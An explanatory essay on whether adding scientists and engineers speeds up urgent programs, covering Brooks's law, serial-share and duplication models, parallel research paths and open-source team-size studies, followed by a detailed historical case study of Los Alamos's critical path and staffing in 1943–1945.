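# Returns to adding scientists and engineers in wartime and emergency programs

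## How adding people speeds a project up or slows it down

In wars and other emergencies, governments and companies often put more scientists and engineers on a problem, hoping to solve it sooner. During World War II, the United States did this at Los Alamos, where physicists and engineers designed the first atomic bombs, and at MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. British and American chemists did the same in the wartime search for synthetic penicillin, as did vaccine developers and academic scientists when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. How much time the extra people saved matters again now that AI systems have begun to take part in research, because a company could run far more of these systems than the number of people any laboratory could hire.

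The director of an urgent program needs to know how much sooner the work will finish if another hundred people join. That depends on the marginal return, which is the extra progress, or the time saved, from adding one more researcher. The average return, which is total progress divided by headcount, can stay fairly high long after the marginal return has fallen to zero, so a director who judges by the average will keep hiring for too long. Adding people can also increase output without bringing the finish date forward. A laboratory that doubles its staff may produce twice as many designs in a year without delivering the first one any sooner. Both higher output and an earlier finish are valuable in a war, but most studies of team size measure output rather than time to completion.

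### Communication

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, OS/360, gave the best-known account of why adding people helps less than managers expect. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he objected to measuring work in man-months. The cost of a job does vary with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but progress does so only when workers can divide the task and never need to talk to one another, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton.

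When every part of a job must fit every other part, the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the staff. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. In an invented example, everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair needs 15 minutes of conversation a week. In a group of 10, each member spends 2¼ hours talking, which leaves the group about 378 hours for other work. In a group of 80, each member spends nearly 20 hours talking, and the group has 1,620 hours left. An 81st person adds nothing to that total, because the 20 hours of work they do only replace the quarter of an hour that each of the other 80 loses by talking to them. At 100 people, the total falls to 1,525 hours. The average member of the group of 80 still does about 20 hours of useful work a week, so a director who looked only at the average would not see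 that adding another person gains nothing.

Organizations reduce the number of pairs of people who must coordinate by dividing staff into teams. If a director divides 100 people into ten teams of ten and has only the ten leaders confer across teams, there are 450 pairs within the teams and 45 among the leaders, for a total of 495 instead of 4,950. People then spend correspondingly less time informing each other and assigning, reviewing and reconciling work. However, a question from one team to another must now pass through two leaders, and the arrangement works only if the job can be divided into ten parts with few connections between them.

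Brooks favored a more radical version, the "surgical team" proposed by his colleague Harlan Mills. One chief programmer designs and writes the program. A copilot checks the ideas, an administrator handles money and space, an editor finishes the documents, and others supply tools and tests. Many people contribute, but very few have to agree on the design.

### Ramp-up and the late project

A project also loses output while newcomers learn the work and experienced staff teach them. This loss is central to what Brooks said about OS/360. At its peak the project had more than 1,000 people working on it, including programmers, clerks, secretaries and machine operators, and he estimated that it probably took 5,000 man-years from 1963 through 1966. According to Wikipedia's *The Mythical Man-Month*, he had himself added workers when it was falling behind. This experience led him to what programmers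 now call Brooks's law, which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks argues for his law with a worked example rather than a record of OS/360. Three people have a job estimated at 12 man-months, so they plan to finish in four months, with a milestone at the end of each. They reach the first milestone a month late. Nine man-months of work remain and only two months are left, so the job now needs 4½ people, and the manager adds two. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so three of the five do none of the estimated work that month. At the end of the third month, seven man-months of work remain. The five people, now all trained, can do only five man-months of work in the last month, so they will miss the date.

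It is less clear whether the enlarged team finishes later than the original three would have. The three would have needed three more months, finishing at the end of the fifth. If training were the only added work, the enlarged team would need 7/5 of a month after the end of the third, and would finish at 4.4 months. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined, because he also counted the work of redividing the tasks among five people and a longer system test. To cancel the gain, these would have to take three man-months, a third of all the work that remained when the manager acted. That is possible, and Brooks had seen more such projects than most of his readers, but the figure is not a measurement. The increase in total labor is more certain. Even if redividing the work took no effort, the enlarged team would use 18 man-months, while the original three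 would have used 15.

Later simulations gave similar results. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) described a computer model of software development and ran it on the staffing of an actual project, in part to test how far people and months are interchangeable. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, published the same year, he found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and learn the job could raise a simulated project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. He and Stuart Madnick applied the approach to Brooks's law in a 1991 book and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more costly but does not always make it later. They found that adding people early is much safer, because newcomers slow the work at once and need weeks to make up for it. These results come from a model and depend on the learning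 curve its builders assumed. But in at least one real project, which R. D. Stutzke used to check a simpler model, managers doubled the staff after a slip halfway through and still met the original date.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, argued that the law describes the final phases of a project and that staff who join earlier can help. Unlike a late software project, a wartime laboratory that recruits hard in its first months has long enough to make up the time it spends on training.

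Brooks thought large teams were wasteful but unavoidable for really large systems. He calculated that, if people and months were interchangeable, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years to bring OS/360 to the same state. Ten excellent programmers would still have needed ten years, even if they were seven times as productive as mediocre ones and seven times as productive again because so few people had to communicate. By then the product might have been obsolete.

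### Steps that have to wait

Some work cannot be divided. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought much of debugging was similar, because a programmer often cannot find the second fault until the first is fixed. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, sets a project's earliest possible finish. People who join work off this path may do it well without bringing the finish date forward.

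A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Call s the serial share, the fraction of the project's original duration that added workers cannot shorten. With N times the original staff, that part still takes s, while the rest shrinks from 1−s to (1−s)/N. The project therefore runs faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1−s)/N).

If a quarter of the work cannot be divided among people (s = 0.25), ten times the staff makes the project about 3.1 times as fast, a hundred times the staff makes it about 3.9 times as fast, and no number of people can make it more than 4 times as fast. A program planned to take 24 months would take 7.8 months with ten times the staff, and another tenfold increase would save about seven more weeks. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it for processors working in parallel. It overstates the gain from adding people because it assumes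 that the rest of the work can be divided perfectly, with no time spent on meetings or training.

Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling software illustrates how large s can be. He allowed a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing components and a quarter for testing the whole system. If extra programmers could speed up only the coding, an unlimited supply of them would make the project 1.2 times as fast. This is an extreme case, because teams can also divide some of the planning and testing.

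The formula also treats the serial share as fixed, but managers can change it. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, built a model around constraints on the order of tasks, which they called concurrence relationships. How much work is ready to start depends on how much is already finished, so a project may have too few people in one month and too little for them to do in another. A director can also overlap steps, for instance by building a factory before the design is final. This shortens the critical path, but the factory may have to be rebuilt if the design changes.

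### Duplication

Even when work divides well, two researchers may spend the same month discovering the same thing. Economists who study growth fold this into a single number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the rate of progress is

Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labor. The exponent β determines whether advances become harder as knowledge accumulates. The duplication exponent, λ, describes only the effect of having more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress per month. If λ is 0.75 they make 5.6 times as much, and if it is 0.5 they make 3.2 times as much.

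In this model, the exponent λ is also the ratio of what one more researcher adds to what the average researcher contributes. At λ = 0.5, a director who estimates a new recruit's value from the laboratory's average output per researcher will overestimate it by a factor of two.

Duplication and serial steps both produce diminishing returns, but of very different kinds. The table shows the speed-up under each, calculated from the two formulas and, for λ, on the assumption that the project needs a fixed amount of progress.

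| Staff multiplied by | Serial share 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 178 | 32 |

If staff doubled, it would be very hard to tell from the results which limit applied, and even with a tenfold increase the first and last columns are nearly equal. At a thousandfold they differ by a factor of eight. Someone who has watched laboratories double in size therefore knows rather little about what a thousandfold increase would do. λ is also a summary of outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the returns to scale in research effort at one time, and an estimate of it will include the effects of crowded meetings and weaker recruits along with genuine duplication.

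### Parallel paths

Having several groups work toward the same goal can be useful when nobody knows which approach will work, because each group can try a different one. The economist Richard Nelson made the case for these parallel paths in 1961. He argued that early estimates of a design's cost and performance are poor, and that the early stages of development are often cheap compared with the later ones. A director can therefore benefit from starting several designs, learning from the first results, and dropping the worse ones before the expensive work begins.

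Suppose each approach takes one team a year to try and has a 20 percent chance of success, independent of the others. If each team tries a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, with five teams and about 89 percent with ten. The marginal return falls here too, from 20 percentage points for the first team to less than 7 for the sixth.

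The time saved is still large. If one team tries the approaches one after another, and there are always more to try, it will need five years on average. Five teams working in parallel will need about a year and a half. They use about 7.4 team-years instead of 5, so the program costs roughly half as much again but finishes three and a half years sooner. Most governments at war would accept that. Even if most of the teams produce nothing anyone uses, the director was not necessarily wrong to hire them.

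The example depends on the five approaches being independent. If they all rest on the same untested assumption, they will all fail if it is wrong, and four of the five teams really are duplicating work. A sixth team that copies the fifth adds little except protection against bad luck in the lab. The value of extra people under uncertainty therefore depends on whether there are distinct ideas for them to try, which a headcount does not show.

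### What a shorter schedule costs

Economists call the exchange in the last example a time–cost trade-off. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer described it for American weapons programs in 1962, and Edwin Mansfield and colleagues estimated it for industrial innovations in 1971. In both works, a project's cost rises as its managers shorten the schedule. The natural measure is an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises for each one percent cut in time.

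Barry Boehm estimated how a software project's schedule affects its cost, using data from about 63 projects, most of them in aerospace. The cheapest schedule, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months. A job of 1,000 man-months is cheapest at 25 months, with an average staff of 40, and a job eight times as large takes only twice as long, with an average staff of 160. Large staffs are therefore normal on large jobs. Cost rises sharply when managers try to finish sooner, and hardly any project in his sample finished in less than three quarters of the calculated time, however many people worked on it.

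A critic of Brooks's law, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), prefers the "Shortest Possible Schedule Theorem", which holds that extra staff can bring a completion date forward, but that managers cannot count on cutting more than about 25 percent from the nominal schedule. This rule is more useful to a director than Brooks's because it allows for a gain and gives its approximate limit. However, it comes from software projects with a known goal, and it is not known how well it applies to a search for something that may not exist, such as a workable synthesis of a drug.

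### Measurements on open-source teams

Two groups at ETH Zurich studied how output changes with team size in open-source software projects and reached opposite conclusions. Volunteers and employees write this software in public, and the website GitHub keeps a dated record of every change, so researchers can count both the people and the output for thousands of projects. Didier Sornette and colleagues reported in 2014 that 104 of 164 projects had rising returns, meaning that output grew by a larger proportion than the team did. Two years later, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found falling returns in all 58 projects they examined.

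The first explanation was that the two groups had studied different projects. Sornette's group sampled at random and got mostly small ones, 134 of them with fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes's group deliberately chose projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette (2016) made this argument in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply to Scholtes, and held that rising returns last only up to about 30 to 50 developers. They added that they had studied bursts of activity, while Scholtes had studied averages.

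Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested that explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. The results depended more on the method than on the choice of projects. Sornette's method gave rising returns nearly everywhere, including among Scholtes's large projects, and Scholtes's method gave falling returns in most of Sornette's small projects.

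Gut and Goldman traced part of the disagreement to two technical choices. Sornette's group had divided each project's history into 250-day periods, estimated the slope of output against team size in each, and averaged only the slopes that differed from zero by a strict test of statistical significance. This filter tends to exclude low slopes, so the average is too high. Scholtes's group had used each project's whole history. Many projects begin when a few people upload code they have already written elsewhere, so the record shows a very small team producing a great deal, and later, larger teams seem unproductive by comparison. Gut and Goldman removed the significance filter from the Sornette group's method and the first 330 days of each project from the Scholtes group's.

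| Method | Projects chosen by | Rising returns, original method | Rising returns, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

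The replication counts more projects with rising returns than the 104 in the original paper. The corrections narrow the gap between the two methods, but when both corrected methods are run on all the projects, the shares with rising returns still differ by nearly 49 percentage points.

The two groups also counted team members differently, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gut and Goldman describe this difference but did not test its effect. Sornette's group counted only people who contributed in the same five days as the output, while Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. In a busy week more people contribute and more gets done, and a five-day count leaves out everyone who was inactive in the quiet weeks. A program director has to house and pay people in the quiet weeks too, so the longer count, which is associated with falling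 returns, is more useful to the director.

The most careful study on that side is *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022). The researchers drew 201 projects from ten bands of team size, ranging from two people to 1,711, so that small projects would not dominate the result. They discarded the very largest and smallest changes to limit the effect of uploaded code, and compared eight measures of output, most of which were closely correlated. Among teams whose members edited the code of similar numbers of colleagues and did a similar share of their editing on other people's code, teams twice as large had 22 to 30 percent lower average productivity per member.

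Even after a fall of that size, the larger team produces more in total. Twice as many people, on average 70 to 78 percent as productive as before, produce 1.40 to 1.56 times the output. Expressed as an exponent, like λ, that is about 0.49 to 0.64. The added people contribute roughly half as much as the original team, which is a poor return but still a gain, whereas Brooks's law, taken literally, predicts that adding people to a late project delays it further.

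This finding needs caution because team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in productivity, and productivity among small teams varied ten-thousandfold. Other evidence is mixed. Gut and Goldman cite an analysis of industrial projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who could not establish economies or diseconomies of scale in most categories. They also cite Murić and colleagues, who studied GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found rising returns that weakened beyond ten people. Those projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest, an arrangement similar to Mills's surgical team. The open-source studies measured how much code people changed, not whether a larger team reached a given goal sooner.

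### The missing comparison

To measure how much time extra people saved, one would have to run the same program twice, once with them and once without. Nobody could have done this for any of the wartime or emergency programs. Comparing Los Alamos with a smaller project does not help much, because the smaller project had a different problem to solve.

Comparisons across many projects can also mislead, because managers do not add people at random. McConnell cites a British study of "runaway" projects, those more than 30 percent over their planned schedule or budget, in which about half of the managers had tried to regain control by adding staff. In such data, added staff will correlate with late delivery even if every addition helped. Comparisons of wartime programs can instead overstate the benefit of adding people. The programs that governments considered most urgent received the most scientists,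 but they also had priority for money, materials and factories, which might account for a quick finish as much as the scientists do.

In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2020) study the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American agency that ran dozens of wartime research programs and started the work on atomic fission. They observe that people who want to copy the wartime model often invoke the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb program, and overlook the wider effort it was part of. Gross and Sampat think several features of the agency remain relevant in a crisis, but they caution against generalizing too freely from World War II.

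Each program ran only once, so the best available evidence is the order of events inside it. More designers could not have brought the completion date forward while a finished design was waiting for material, but they might have while material was waiting for a design. The dates of such events can put an upper limit, sometimes close to zero, on how much time extra people could have saved in a given month, but they don't show how much time the added people actually saved.

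## Los Alamos: work that had to wait for uranium and plutonium

The Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It was part of the Manhattan Project and was small compared with the organizations that made the explosive material. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961) write in *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history, that the scientists had to have a bomb ready for production by the time usable quantities of uranium-235 or plutonium arrived. The laboratory made two kinds of bomb, and different factors delayed the completion of each.

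### Two materials and two designs

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight. Making plutonium-239 first requires building a reactor, where it forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Chemists can then extract it from the uranium because it is a different element.

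When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the atom can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split more atoms. This chain reaction grows only if the lump of material is larger than the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller one. In the laboratory's opening lectures, the physicist Robert Serber estimated the critical mass at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 for plutonium, assuming a shell of uranium-238 to reflect neutrons back. Both figures were close, though he had guessed at much of the data.

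A bomb has to keep its material below the critical point and then bring it past that point very quickly. In the gun method, a propellant charge fires one piece of material down a barrel into another. In implosion, explosives surround a ball of material and squeeze it from all sides, and it becomes critical because fewer neutrons escape from denser metal. Implosion is much faster than the gun method. Speed matters because of predetonation, in which a stray neutron can start the reaction while the material is still coming together, and the bomb then blows itself apart, releasing little of its energy.

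Although unusual, the gun was a piece of artillery, and naval gunmakers knew how to build it. Implosion had no such precedent. Early photographs of imploding metal cylinders showed jets running ahead of the main mass, and for a time some people wondered whether the jets were optical illusions. The eventual remedy was explosive lenses, shaped blocks that turn several outward-spreading detonations into one wave moving inward. Workers had to cast these blocks in accurate molds.

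### Three ways to separate uranium

The plants that made the uranium and plutonium were the first and longest part of the critical path. In 1942 nobody knew which way of separating uranium isotopes would work on an industrial scale, so the project's leaders backed several at once. They dropped the centrifuge late that year. In February 1943, builders broke ground at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for Y-12, a plant that sent beams of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter ions follow a tighter curve. Later that year they started building K-25, which pumped a uranium gas through a series of thousands of porous barriers that each let through slightly more of the lighter molecules. Engineers struggled to make a suitable barrier, and K-25 supplied nothing useful until early 1945. A third plant, S-50, held a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, which makes the lighter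 molecules drift toward the hot side.

Y-12 enriched uranium in two stages. The first, called alpha, produced uranium containing about 14 percent uranium-235, and the second, called beta, enriched it further. Hawkins and colleagues graph the highly enriched uranium that Los Alamos had received by the first bomb test, in July 1945. This uranium was all that the project had produced. Every shipment came from the beta stage, and the share of uranium-235 rose over time from 63 to 89 percent.

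By the spring of 1945 the operators were running all three plants in series, so a reader of the graph would be wrong to conclude that S-50 and K-25 were wasted. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to nearly 0.9 percent, K-25 raised it to several percent, and Y-12 did the remaining enrichment. S-50 could not have made bomb material by itself, but a ton of uranium at 0.89 percent contains a quarter more uranium-235 than a ton at 0.71 percent, so a plant that handles the same tonnage can deliver roughly a quarter more. In the usual argument for parallel paths, the director drops the weaker approaches once the early results are in, but here they were useful because each could do part of the enrichment.

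The history of S-50 is also good evidence that a scientist could have brought the uranium date forward. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing its process for the Navy since early in the war, but the Manhattan Project's leaders had passed over it because they considered it only as a way to do the whole enrichment. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that it could supply partly enriched uranium to the other plants. S-50 started up that September, although leaks held back its output for months. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later regretted that nobody had thought of this sooner. If someone had in 1943, the uranium might have arrived earlier, though it is hard to say by how much. That would have taken one well-informed person with the right idea, and a larger staff at Los Alamos would have made this only a little more likely.

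### What the scientists could do with samples

While the plants were being built, the physicists measured what they could on very little material. In July 1943 they finished their first nuclear experiment, which used a barely visible speck of plutonium. They were testing whether plutonium releases enough neutrons when it splits, and found that it releases slightly more than uranium-235 does. The project had already decided to build its plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the same official history, makes clear that nobody had shown by experiment before that July that plutonium would release any neutrons at all. Waiting for this result would have been more cautious, but the leaders saved months by going ahead without it.

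Los Alamos received its first plutonium for chemical work in October 1943 and its first workable amounts in March 1944, about four months after a pilot reactor started running at Oak Ridge. Before then the chemists practiced on other elements, including uranium. The gun designers had an even better substitute in ordinary uranium metal, which has the same mechanical properties as uranium-235, so they could fire it into targets without using any of the scarce material. Such substitutes let much of the work go ahead before the real material arrived, but they couldn't be used to study properties that only the real material had.

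The first enriched uranium went into a small reactor called the Water Boiler, which held a solution of uranium enriched to 14 percent uranium-235. The building was ready in February 1944. In late April the physicists tested the plumbing with ordinary uranium, and by the time they finished, enough enriched uranium had arrived. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on May 9, at almost exactly the critical mass the theorists had predicted, though the close match was partly luck. According to the official history, there was some unnecessary delay because the Los Alamos group didn't have full access to what physicists in Chicago had learned from building the first reactor. Better communication would have prevented that delay, but adding people might not have.

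Hanford's first large reactor started in September 1944 and shut down on its own within about a day because xenon-135, one of its waste products, absorbed neutrons. The pilot reactor had not run at high enough power to reveal the problem. DuPont's engineers had built in about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling these solved the problem. Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945 and, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design*, began to receive it in quantity in May.

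### The plutonium gun

For its first year the laboratory expected to use plutonium in a gun, and its ordnance staff worked mainly on that design. Plutonium gives off particles that knock neutrons out of any light elements mixed with it, and those neutrons can start the chain reaction too early. To avoid this predetonation, the designers wanted a muzzle speed of 3,000 feet per second, near the upper limit for guns of the time. A gun's weight rises with the square of the speed, and this one had to fit inside an aircraft. The Naval Gun Factory was making the first special guns by September 1943. That month the designers began test firings with a 3-inch naval gun, and the special guns arrived in March 1944. By that summer, firing tests had thoroughly proved the design.

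The chemists were meanwhile trying to remove the light elements. For three of these elements, the gun required less than one part per million. The chemists had to develop new methods of analysis and use an air-conditioned building to keep out dust. By August 1944 they had nearly reached the goal.

Another possible source of neutrons, besides impurities, was heavy atoms that split without being struck. A group under the physicist Emilio Segrè found that this happened too rarely to matter in plutonium made with a cyclotron, a particle accelerator. But other physicists had been measuring how uranium-235 responds to slow neutrons, for a type of bomb that the laboratory later gave up. Their results implied that an atom can sometimes absorb a neutron without splitting. When plutonium-239 does this, it becomes plutonium-240. Plutonium in a reactor is exposed to far more neutrons than plutonium from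 a cyclotron, so it would contain more plutonium-240, and the plutonium-240 share would grow the longer the fuel stayed in the reactor.

Segrè's group received its first small samples of plutonium from the pilot reactor in April 1944. By July, its measurements had confirmed that the samples contained plutonium-240, which splits on its own very often. Plutonium from Hanford would contain more of it because of heavier exposure in the reactor, and any gun would have been too slow for that material. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required a plant to separate two isotopes of nearly equal weight, as at Oak Ridge, and nobody could have built one in time. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun and, in August, reorganized itself around implosion.

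Adding physicists would not have led to this discovery much earlier. Measurements of plutonium from cyclotrons had been reassuring because it contained almost no plutonium-240, and a second team measuring the same samples would have got the same result. Theorists might have predicted the isotope earlier, but the prediction did not include how often it splits. Once samples from a reactor arrived, the speed of the work depended heavily on how much plutonium they contained. If plutonium-240 makes up 1 percent of a ten-microgram sample, about four of its atoms split spontaneously in a day, however many physicists are counting. A larger sample would have shortened the wait, and only a reactor could provide it.

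The laboratory had prepared well for this measurement, partly by accident. In the summer of 1943 it received a report from France that the physicist Frédéric Joliot had found unexpected neutrons coming from polonium. The scientists doubted the report, but it led them to start developing very sensitive neutron counters. Extra staff might have saved at most some of the time between April and July 1944.

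The work on the plutonium gun was not all lost, because the tests had settled most of the problems of the slower uranium gun. The leaders had also been raising the priority of implosion since October 1943, so they had an alternative. But the chemists had worked for more than a year toward a purity standard that plutonium-240 made pointless, since it would produce many neutrons however pure the metal was.

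### Uranium: a finished gun and no material

The two bombs that remained reached the end of the critical path in very different ways.

| | Uranium gun bomb | Plutonium implosion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of main plant began | February 1943 (Y-12) | 1943 (Hanford) |
| First workable samples at Los Alamos | Spring 1944 | March 1944 |
| Special parts arrived | October 1944 (guns) | From May 1945 (full-size lens molds) |
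| Laboratory froze the design | February 1945 | End of February 1945 |
| Nuclear parts | Last parts cast July 24, 1945 | Full-size hemispheres tested by June 12, 1945 |
| First explosion | August 6, 1945 (Hiroshima) | July 16, 1945 (Trinity test) |

One small group designed the uranium gun, which needed only about a third of the plutonium gun's muzzle speed. New guns took six months to procure, so the ones ordered in March 1944 came in October. While they waited, the designers fired 20-millimeter and 3-inch guns at scale models of the target, and they had a fairly firm design by the time the full-size gun was ready to fire in December. The first full-size target case they tried was the best they ever had. They used it in four test firings, and it then became part of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

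The laboratory froze the uranium bomb's design in February 1945, but its metallurgists did not cast the last uranium parts until July 24. A cruiser waited at San Francisco for the projectile and delivered it to Tinian, the island base in the Pacific, on July 26. Aircraft brought the remaining parts on July 28 and 29. The team asked permission to drop the bomb as early as August 1 and then waited for the weather. Even if twice as many designers had finished the gun in the autumn of 1944, the bomb would still have had to wait for its uranium.

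Material alone may not have set the date. Hawkins and colleagues report that the laboratory had scheduled the final casting for July 26 more than a year in advance. The simplest explanation is that the planners had a good forecast of Oak Ridge's deliveries, but people also tend to pace their work to a deadline. Preparations for the flight also ran late. The first batch of modified bombers flew poorly, replacements came only in the spring of 1945, and technical work on Tinian did not really begin until July. If the uranium had arrived in April, these preparations might have set the date instead.

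A more serious objection is that the gun design required so much uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, about four times Serber's critical mass. The gun was easy to design partly because it used so much of this material, the scarcest ingredient. An implosion bomb can work with much less. The laboratory considered building one with uranium but had ruled it out by February 1945, because calculations showed it would be considerably less efficient than a plutonium bomb and because implosion was still so uncertain. If a larger staff had mastered implosion by the end of 1944, the uranium available in the spring might have been enough for a bomb. But implosion was the laboratory's hardest problem, and the larger staff would have had to solve it at least half a year sooner than the laboratory did.

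### Plutonium: two limits at nearly the same time

Bomb design, rather than the supply of plutonium, nearly became the limit on the plutonium bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *Reorganizing for the Final Push*, Hanford's plutonium had no place in wartime plans in the autumn of 1944 without a breakthrough in implosion. The prospects were so poor that the laboratory assigned one division to look for alternatives that it had earlier rejected as too inefficient.

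At the end of February 1945 the leaders settled on the lens design and drew up a schedule. The full-size lens molds were due on April 2 but were not finished until May. Molds had been a bottleneck since October. Outside firms could not make them at first, so the laboratory's machinists changed the design, worked out how to produce them, and sent people to teach the firms. Enough molds for the test arrived with only days to spare. The laboratory made up much of the delay by allowing less time for final engineering tests.

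The time needed to produce and shape the plutonium limited how much a faster design could have saved. The laboratory had made and tested two full-size plutonium hemispheres by June 12, 34 days before the Trinity test in southern New Mexico on July 16. Even if the explosives had been ready, the test could not have come much more than a month earlier unless the metallurgists had also worked faster or Hanford had delivered sooner. For the same reason, if the laboratory had discovered plutonium-240 in April 1944 instead of July and turned to implosion three months sooner, it could have gained at most about five weeks.

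The true saving was probably smaller. The organizers blamed both the molds and the tight plutonium production schedule when they gave up their original test date of July 4. In mid-June they thought July 13 was the earliest possible date, and they later added three days to fit in important experiments. More staff at the test site might have saved those three days. But the government had promised to hold the test as soon as possible after July 15, so an earlier date may have had little value.

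The Department of Energy gives more weight to people. It lists shortages of staff, "particularly of physicists," among the main problems of late 1944, along with trouble getting supplies, and says the scientists, machinists and soldiers who then joined kept the laboratory on schedule. This is compatible with a limit of about a month. Without those people there might have been no plutonium bomb in 1945, so their average return was very high. The marginal return to adding still more was low, because they could not have used plutonium that Hanford had not yet made. By the spring of 1945, another toolmaker who could make a lens mold would probably have helped the schedule more than another physicist.

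The second plutonium bomb, dropped on Nagasaki, depended on manufacturers to the end. The company making its electrical firing units fell so far behind that the first live test of one with high explosive did not take place until August 4. The plan at one time was to drop the bomb on August 20, and later on August 11. Forecasters then predicted good weather for August 9 and five bad days after it, so the team on Tinian agreed to be ready two days early. Everyone involved understood that the rush made success less certain.

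## Los Alamos: how the staff grew and what the newcomers did

The first plan for Los Alamos provided for about 100 scientists and a somewhat larger total staff. In May 1945 the laboratory employed 2,231 people. Hawkins and colleagues report that the working population doubled about every nine months and that nobody foresaw this when the army chose the site. The army had accepted a remote mesa partly because it expected a small project. Most of the people who joined were not physicists, so the growth in total staff is weaker evidence of the value of adding scientists than it appears.

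### The size of the laboratory

The May 1945 total in the table is a count. The estimates are rough because they come from applying the nine-month doubling time to that count.

| Date | Laboratory staff | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1943 (plan) | Somewhat over 100 | All civilian |
| November 1943 | About 560 (estimate) | Mostly civilian |
| August 1944 | About 1,100 (estimate) | Civilians and a growing number of soldiers |
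| May 1945 | 2,231 | 1,109 civilians, 1,055 soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, 67 others |
| July 1945 | About 2,600 (estimate) | Half civilian |

The Special Engineer Detachment was an army unit for enlisted men with technical training. The other 67 belonged to the Women's Army Corps, which supplied several scientists and a larger number of technical and office workers. If there were few soldiers in the laboratory in November 1943, the detachment accounted for roughly 60 percent of the staff's growth from then to May 1945.

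Scientists and senior administrators were the largest group among the civilians, while most of the soldiers were technicians. This suggests there were several hundred civilian scientists. About 300 soldiers also had college degrees, mainly in engineering, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

The machine shops and the three divisions that engineered the bombs together had more than half the staff in 1945. The two main shops employed 446 men at their peak in late June. The chemistry and metallurgy division had nearly 400 people in July, while the theory and nuclear research divisions stayed small.

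These figures leave out most of the town. Edith Truslow, who wrote the volume on the town for the official history by Hawkins and colleagues, put its population at 5,675 at the end of 1944 and about 8,200 in 1945. These totals include families, guards, construction crews and the civil servants who ran the army post, of whom there were about 1,700 in March 1945. The laboratory also depended on purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, which had about 300 employees at their peak.

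The Manhattan Project as a whole was far larger than Los Alamos. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Manhattan Project employment graph 1942-1946* shows contractor employment peaking at about 125,000 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that Los Alamos barely registers on this graph, with "a couple thousand people at most." Most of the people counted built and ran factories, so the project's total employment is not good evidence of what a huge number of scientists can do.

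### Who was hard to hire

By 1943 other war work had taken most of the country's scientists. Oppenheimer built his first staff around university groups that were studying fast neutrons under his direction. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, helped free others from their jobs, including Robert Bacher and Hans Bethe from the MIT Radiation Laboratory.

Many of the first arrivals came as working teams with their own equipment. Robert Wilson's group from Princeton went to Harvard first, learned to run the cyclotron there, took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Other groups brought three more accelerators from Wisconsin and Illinois. These teams needed little help getting started because their members already knew each other and their machines. In the second half of April 1943 the laboratory held conferences that brought everyone up to date on the physics of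 the bomb and settled the research program.

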